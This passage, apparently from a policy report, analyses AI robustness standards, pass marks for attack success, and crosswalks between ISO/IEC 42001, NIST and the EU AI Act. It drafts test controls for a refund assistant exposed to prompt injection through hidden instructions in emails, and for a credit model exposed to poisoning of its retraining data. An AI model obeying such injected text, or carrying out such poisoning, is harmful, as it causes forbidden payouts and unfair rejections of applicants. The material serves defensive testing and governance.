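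The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has described the European committee's AI standards as focused on procedure and documentation. It suggested that the European Commission write common specifications for concerns the standards don't cover, and that a benchmarking institute take up questions the committee avoids or answers badly. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

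Standards outside AI already set fixed pass marks for resisting deliberate attack. Under the European standards for burglar-resistant doors, a tester attacks a door with a specified set of tools. A class RC 2 door must hold for three minutes, and a class RC 3 door must hold for five against a tester who also has a crowbar. An RC 3 rating does not guarantee that the door will keep out every burglar. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, similarly rates attacks by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment they require.

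These standards work because they define the attacker before setting the required result. AI standards could do the same, but their definitions of the attacker would need updating far more often. Crowbars have changed little in ten years, whereas better attack software can make an unchanged model look far weaker, as it did with Sonnet 5.

### The case for a threshold the provider chooses

How many successful attacks a company can bear depends on what each one costs. If *L* is the loss it accepts in a month, *n* the number of hostile attempts it expects and *c* the cost of each success, the highest tolerable success rate is

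*p* = *L* / (*n* × *c*)

A retailer that accepts losses of €2,000 a month, expects 1,000 hostile emails in that time and loses €200 per successful attack can tolerate an attack success rate of 1%. If it lowers its refund ceiling to €50, it can tolerate 4% from the same model. Under a fixed threshold of 1%, the model would still have to meet 1% after the change, even though the lower ceiling is probably the retailer's cheapest and most reliable protection.

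A standard can also stay useful for longer if it lets providers choose the threshold. A 1% threshold written into a standard in 2026 would be based on the attack methods known then, and revising it could take years. A duty to set a threshold and justify it against current attacks would still make sense after the methods changed.

The formula has a weakness, however, because *n* depends on *p*. Once an email works, its author will send it again and may post it on a forum. If the retailer then gets 10,000 hostile emails a month, the tolerable rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. A provider that sets its own threshold therefore has to guess how attackers will behave, and it would save money by assuming there will be few of them. The formula also assumes that the company bears the loss, but the loss can fall on someone who never agreed to any value of *L*, such as a rejected job applicant.

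Each side is right about a different part of the requirement. A standard can specify the attacker, the measure and the form of the report for every company, because none of these depends on how much loss a company can accept. It could define a few classes of attacker, as the door standards do, from a bored customer to a well-funded criminal group. The retailer could then choose a class and a threshold for its own refunds. Lawmakers or a sector standard would set the minimum for hiring, where other people bear the harm.

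A pass mark would work only if different testers reached similar results. Standards writers could check this by giving five laboratories identical copies of one assistant, the same information about it and the same ten days to attack it. If the laboratories' attack success rates ranged from 0.8% to 1.2%, a pass mark of 2% would give the same result at all five. If the rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, whether a product passed would depend mostly on which laboratory the company had hired. In that case, the standards writers would do better to require a clear report of the attack than to treat the number as precise.

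### Who gets to see how the number is chosen

A pass mark of 1% or 0.1% could determine which hiring tools stay on the European market. Companies that sell such tools help write the standards, and outsiders can see little of that work.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained about this to the European Ombudsman in 2025. It argued that large technology companies dominate the committee and that the public should know whom the experts work for. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision of 25 November, which found no maladministration by the Commission. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted that the Commission takes steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their standards. But she encouraged it to press them for more transparency and made several suggestions.

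The European Commission's reply shows how closed the process is. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating bodies. Their online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. The Commission cites a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey offers some reassurance about the mix of experts, but it doesn't show who wrote the clause on acceptance criteria.

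The Commission also objects to applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems. The objection is fair, since people who have defended a model against real attackers know which tests are realistic. But publishing the names of the experts' employers wouldn't exclude anyone. There may be good reason to keep a test's hostile CVs secret, so that vendors can't train on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the threshold or the arguments for it.

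In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission interprets the ruling as applying only after it has cited a standard in the Official Journal. On that reading, a job applicant has a right to see the pass mark only after it has taken legal effect. Before then, the public enquiry is the main chance to object, and under the faster procedure the committee can postpone dealing with those objections until the next edition.

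## Whether a governance control can be traced to a robustness test

The retailer can't wait for the next edition, because people are already asking about its refund assistant. An auditor uses the terms of ISO/IEC 42001, an American business partner uses those of the NIST framework, and the insurer only wants to know how hard the assistant is to fool. Many companies handle this with a crosswalk, a table that matches the items of one framework to those of another. If the matches are good, someone should be able to follow them from a line in a governance framework to an attack test with a result.

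### What a match asserts

To make a crosswalk, an analyst breaks each document into separate requirements, labels them by subject and pairs those with similar labels. Dhiman used roughly this method, extracting roles, risk concepts, types of control and kinds of evidence from the official texts and then looking for counterparts.

The labels and the criteria for a match are both matters of judgment. A match may mean only that two items concern the same subject. It may also mean that one document would serve as evidence for both, or that an organisation that meets one item automatically meets the other. A cell that just reads "A.6" doesn't show which of these the analyst meant.

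A match on subject can show very little. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), about a common way of connecting language models to tools, sorts its security controls under the four NIST functions. Its example metrics for the Measure function include the rate of injection attempts. The match is correct, but this rate measures how often people try to inject instructions, not how often they succeed. The retailer could also report a low rate because its detector misses most attempts.

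Confusion also arises because NIST and CEN use "control" differently. NIST's broad definition includes a filter that keeps hostile emails out. In prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard, CEN uses the word for measures that limit the consequences of an attack, which include the €200 ceiling but not the filter.

Following several matches in a row is riskier still. EC-Council maps seven of its twelve controls, including MC-4 (testing before launch) and the inventory of AI systems, to the life-cycle controls in Annex A.6 of ISO/IEC 42001. Somebody who went from MC-4 to A.6 and back could therefore end up at the inventory, even though each match is defensible. EC-Council calls its mapping to the AI Act "indicative", which is more accurate than its claim that the framework "removes the translation layer".

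*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) sensibly suggests that an audit document should separate what a standard explicitly requires from what the document's author has added. In a crosswalk, this would at least show the retailer which cells it could defend to an auditor by quoting the standard.

### Dhiman's case against one-to-one matches

Dhiman objects to ordinary crosswalks mainly because the three best-known documents cover different things. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system, the NIST framework organises the work of managing risk, and the AI Act regulates particular systems and the companies that provide or use them. The matches between them are therefore many-to-many. One company-wide testing policy might support duties for 40 systems, and a single duty under the Act might need a policy, a test and a log.

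A certificate for the management system therefore doesn't prove that any one system is lawful. Dhiman calls treating it as proof a "category error" that could create legal liability.

Dhiman proposes comparing the documents in five layers, so that a match in one layer doesn't imply a match in the others.

| Layer | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Responsible management of AI | Trustworthy AI | Protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and common market rules |
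| Subject | The organisation's management system | The AI system in its context of use | AI systems by risk class, and the companies responsible for them |
| Treatment of risk | Organisational risk and impact assessments, repeated in a cycle | Risk assessed in context throughout the life cycle | Legal tiers fixed in advance by intended purpose |
| Controls | Annex A, documented procedures and audits | The four functions and their outcomes | Bans, duties for high-risk systems and transparency rules |
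| Evidence | Certificate, Statement of Applicability, audit trail | Risk registers, metrics and evaluations | Technical documentation, logs and declarations of conformity |

The layers also keep conflicting results separate. A credit-scoring system can be legally high-risk even if measurements under the NIST framework show little remaining risk. Dhiman would record both results so that a low measured risk never removes a legal duty.

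Dhiman isn't entirely consistent about the second layer. In the table, the subject of the NIST framework is the AI system in context, but elsewhere in the paper it is the risk-management function. This small slip shows how much the mapping depends on the person doing it.

Dhiman acknowledges that the scheme is conceptual, that nobody has tested it in long-term field studies or controlled experiments, and that the selection of documents was partial. It also assumes a company that runs on cloud services and has central security and compliance teams. It can reduce duplicated work but can't make a certificate count as legal conformity. Dhiman suggests testing the scheme on real systems by counting duplicated controls and detected gaps, and comparing the results with those of companies that handle each framework separately.

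Another weakness is that the evidence layer lists types of document but not their required contents. In Dhiman's credit-scoring example, the shared evidence consists of model documentation, bias and performance evaluations, decision logs and a fundamental rights assessment, with no attack test.

### Following MC-4 to a pass mark

Suppose the retailer lets shoppers pay in instalments and builds a model to score their creditworthiness. Unlike the refund assistant, this tool is probably high-risk under the AI Act, and the retailer is its provider. The table follows MC-4 through the other documents for both systems.

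| Step | What it settles | What is lost or still missing | Who supplies it for the refund assistant | Who supplies it for the credit tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC-Council, MC-4 | One system, tested before launch, with a signed report | Attacker, measure and pass mark | The security team describes the attacker and measure, and the council sets the pass mark | The same people |
| NIST, Measure | Regular evaluation of the system's security, with documented metrics | The signed report is lost, and the attacker, choice of measure and pass mark are still missing | The security team, with executives deciding how much risk to tolerate | The same people |
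| ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A.6 | Processes for managing AI through its life cycle | The particular system is lost too | The head of AI governance, by putting the assistant in the certificate's scope and the test plan | The same person, though the certificate won't prove legal conformity |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | A particular high-risk system and five kinds of weakness | The attacker's skill and budget, the measure and the pass mark | Nobody has to, because the duty probably doesn't apply | The retailer as provider |
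| prEN 18282, clause 11.5 | Relevant attacks, test design and the attacker's knowledge | Probably the attacker's budget and the measure | The security team, if the retailer adopts the standard voluntarily | The retailer, in its technical documentation |
| prEN 18282, clause 11.9 | Acceptance criteria, probably as a duty to set and justify them | The number itself | The finance director, who accepts the loss | The retailer, though an authority can challenge its choice |

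The third step isn't specific to either system, and the fourth is specific only to the credit tool. None of the documents sets a pass mark for either system. *AI Deployment Authorisation* similarly criticises the NIST framework because an organisation can follow it fully and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) views the absence of a pass mark more favourably because it lets organisations fit their evidence to their sector and level of risk. That flexibility is useful if someone then decides what the framework leaves open.

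The crosswalks are least reliable around Article 15. EC-Council matches MC-4 to Article 9, on risk management, and its table has no row for Article 15, which is odd for a security framework. Article 9 is still a reasonable match for MC-4, since it requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. Dhiman matches Article 15 to "lifecycle and security controls" in Annex A, but none of Annex A's nine headings is about security, so an auditor would have to look for attack testing among the life-cycle controls.

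The step to clause 11.5 may also be wrong for the refund assistant. CEN's definitions tie adversarial attacks to inputs with a "small perturbation", such as a slightly altered photograph. A hidden paragraph with an instruction to skip the order check is not a small change, so a test for it might belong under clause 11.8, on red-team testing.

The two systems also need quite different tests. Testers attack the refund assistant by writing hostile emails. For the credit tool, they might move money between accounts to imitate a salary. They might also pose as customers who repay small loans for months, until the retrained model rates people like them as low risk, and then borrow the maximum. A crosswalk could list all of these tests under "robustness testing". The *Cybersecurity guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, has a separate section on adversarial attacks, so it may help the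 retailer plan the credit tool's tests before CEN finishes its standard.

The governance and technical documents each treat the other's subject very briefly. MC-4 and its evidence requirement come to 22 words, of which only "security" refers to attack testing. CEN's prEN 18282 covers technical measures and testing in about 15 pages but puts its recommended organisational controls on one page, in Annex B. That annex is informative, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. This placement is surprising because the European Commission's 2022 draft request, as quoted in a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, called for "suitable organisational and technical solutions". A company could follow the testing clauses closely without learning who should be able to stop a release.

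### A study that scored the gaps

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to measure how much such documents leave out. Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers reviewed the NIST framework, the UK data protection regulator's AI toolkit, and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI, line by line. They recorded a concern wherever following the text as written could weaken security. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.90. This measure corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1.

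They then assigned each concern one of four root causes, a probability from 1 to 5 and a severity from 1 to 4. They multiplied probability by severity to get a risk score of up to 20. Four industry experts checked a subset, mostly the more serious concerns, and at least three had to agree for a concern to stay on the list.

| Document | Concerns | Average risk score | Reported "compliance-security gap" | Same measure, recalculated from the published counts |
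|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 10.54 | 69.23% | 49 of 78, or 63% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 9.21 | 75.00% | 17 of 28, or 61% |
| UK toolkit | 30 | 10.10 | 80.00% | 19 of 30, or 63% |

Madhavan and colleagues conclude that the NIST framework leaves 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed. Their formula divides the concerns rated high or extremely high by all the concerns. Since every concern is already a gap, the result is the share of gaps that are serious, not the share of risks left unaddressed. A framework whose only gap is serious would score 100%, while a framework with 100 serious gaps and 100 minor ones would score 50%.

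The published figures don't fit the formula either. Applying the formula to the paper's counts of serious concerns gives almost the same result for all three documents, so the ranking largely disappears. The discussion section gives yet another figure for NIST, 56.41%.

ALTAI has the worst score, 0.51, on an index of exposure to attack. The index multiplies each root cause's share of the concerns by that cause's share of the total risk score, then adds up the results. It measures how far the concerns share one cause, and would be 1 if they all did and 0.25 if four causes contributed equally. ALTAI scores high because 19 of its 28 concerns have the same cause, but this doesn't show that an attacker would find ALTAI easier to exploit.

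Nobody attacked a system for this study. According to the workshop slides, *Security-First AI Governance* (2025), the study covers written frameworks and not how organisations apply them. Madhavan and colleagues accept that the UK toolkit and ALTAI were never meant to be security standards.

The list of concerns is more useful than the scores. In the NIST material, 32 of the 78 concerns involve processes that the text doesn't define well enough. The text also mentions "acceptable limits" without defining them and "regular tracking" without saying how often. Readers can check these gaps without trusting any index. The same kinds of omission leave MC-4 without a pass mark.

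### A control statement with the missing parts

The retailer could write the missing parts into the control itself, and then attach the references to each framework. The figures here are examples.

| Part | Wording for the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Risk | An outsider hides instructions in text the assistant reads and gets a refund that the policy forbids. |
| Tier | Attack-tested, because strangers can send the assistant text and it can pay them money. |
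| Owner | The assistant's manager is accountable. The head of security chooses the testers and can block a release. The finance director accepts the remaining loss in writing. |
| Threat model | Three experienced attackers know the system prompt and the defences. They have attack software, ten accounts and ten working days, and can write emails, attachments and sellers' notes. |
| Test A | On a copy of the complete system, the attackers make 3,000 attempts using at least 30 different methods, and adapt to earlier failures. Staff also send 500 valid claims. |
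| Test B | An engineer replaces the model with a script that requests a refund every time, whatever the order or amount. |
| Pass mark | In test A, the system pays no forbidden refund and at least 490 of the valid claims. In test B, it pays nothing above €200, nothing without a matching order and no more than 30 refunds an hour. |
| Retest trigger | After any change to the model, prompt, filter or tools, the team repeats test B and a stored set of attacks that once worked. It repeats test A every year and before adding a tool or a new source of text. Between full tests, it runs a two-day version every three months with the latest attack methods. |
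| Evidence | A dated, signed report lists the versions, the testers and what they knew, every attempt and result, and all failed runs. It expires when a retest is due. |

Test B needs no skilled attacker, and any engineer can repeat it exactly. It shows what the retailer would lose if the model were fooled every time. Test A covers the complete system because the model can be fooled. In Gray Swan's harder test, about one attempt in eight succeeded against Fable 5.1 with its extra safeguards. An assistant with a similar weakness could pass test A only if the payment software rejected the refunds the model wrongly requested.

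The failed runs belong in the report because the retailer could otherwise repeat the test until it passed. If the true success rate were 0.1% and the attempts were independent, the assistant would pass about one run in 20. Over 14 runs, it would have a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once.

Some security specialists would object to giving a test so much weight. Schneier's *On AI Security* recommends a report arguing that maximising a benchmark score cannot secure an AI system, because security is a property of the whole system. The report also says that software security moved over 30 years from penetration tests towards standards for the development process. This is a strong argument against accepting the vendor's benchmark result as the pass mark. It applies less to a test of the retailer's own complete system, particularly when the control also names an owner and the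 changes that require a new test.

The retailer still has to get the result back into its risk register. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) offers a formula for a safeguard's effectiveness:

effectiveness = 1 − (attack success rate with the safeguard ÷ attack success rate without it)

By this formula, the extra safeguards on Fable 5.1 were 77% effective in Gray Swan's harder test if breaches are counted by attempt, but only 5% effective if they are counted by scenario. The register should therefore state the unit. It should also keep the original rates, because a cut from 90% to 45% and a cut from 0.2% to 0.1% both count as 50% effective.

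Tracing a control to a test also requires a consistent name for each weakness. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) calls for clear standards for classifying weaknesses specific to AI. Without them, the retailer and its vendor might record the same flaw under different names and not realise they had both found it.

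### What the control would cost to maintain

Most of the cost is testers' time. The estimate below assumes 12 relevant changes a year.

| Task | Working days a year |
|---|---|
| One full test A, with three testers for ten days | 30 |
| Three short tests, each with three testers for two days | 18 |
| Checking the automatic retests after 12 changes, at half a day each | 6 |
| Reviewing the threat model, the owner and the framework references | 2 |
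| Total | 56 |

At €1,000 a day, the control would cost €56,000 a year, which is hard to justify by refund fraud alone. A fraud using 500 accounts would cost €100,000, so the testing would have to prevent one about every 21 months to pay for itself. Preventing leaks of order histories would strengthen the case, but those leaks are harder to put a price on.

A smaller retailer could start with test B, which might take a day to build and then run automatically. Lowering the refund ceiling to €50 would cut the loss from the same fraud to €25,000, although staff would have to approve more refunds. The retailer could then pay for 300 attempts instead of 3,000. If none succeeded, it could only claim, with 95% confidence, that the success rate was below about 1%, but the finance director might reasonably accept that.

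Saving money this way is harder to defend for the credit tool, because an attack that corrupts its training data could cause it to reject honest applicants, who gain nothing from a cheaper test. Once the high-risk duties apply, an authority could also ask why the retailer limited the test to 300 attempts.
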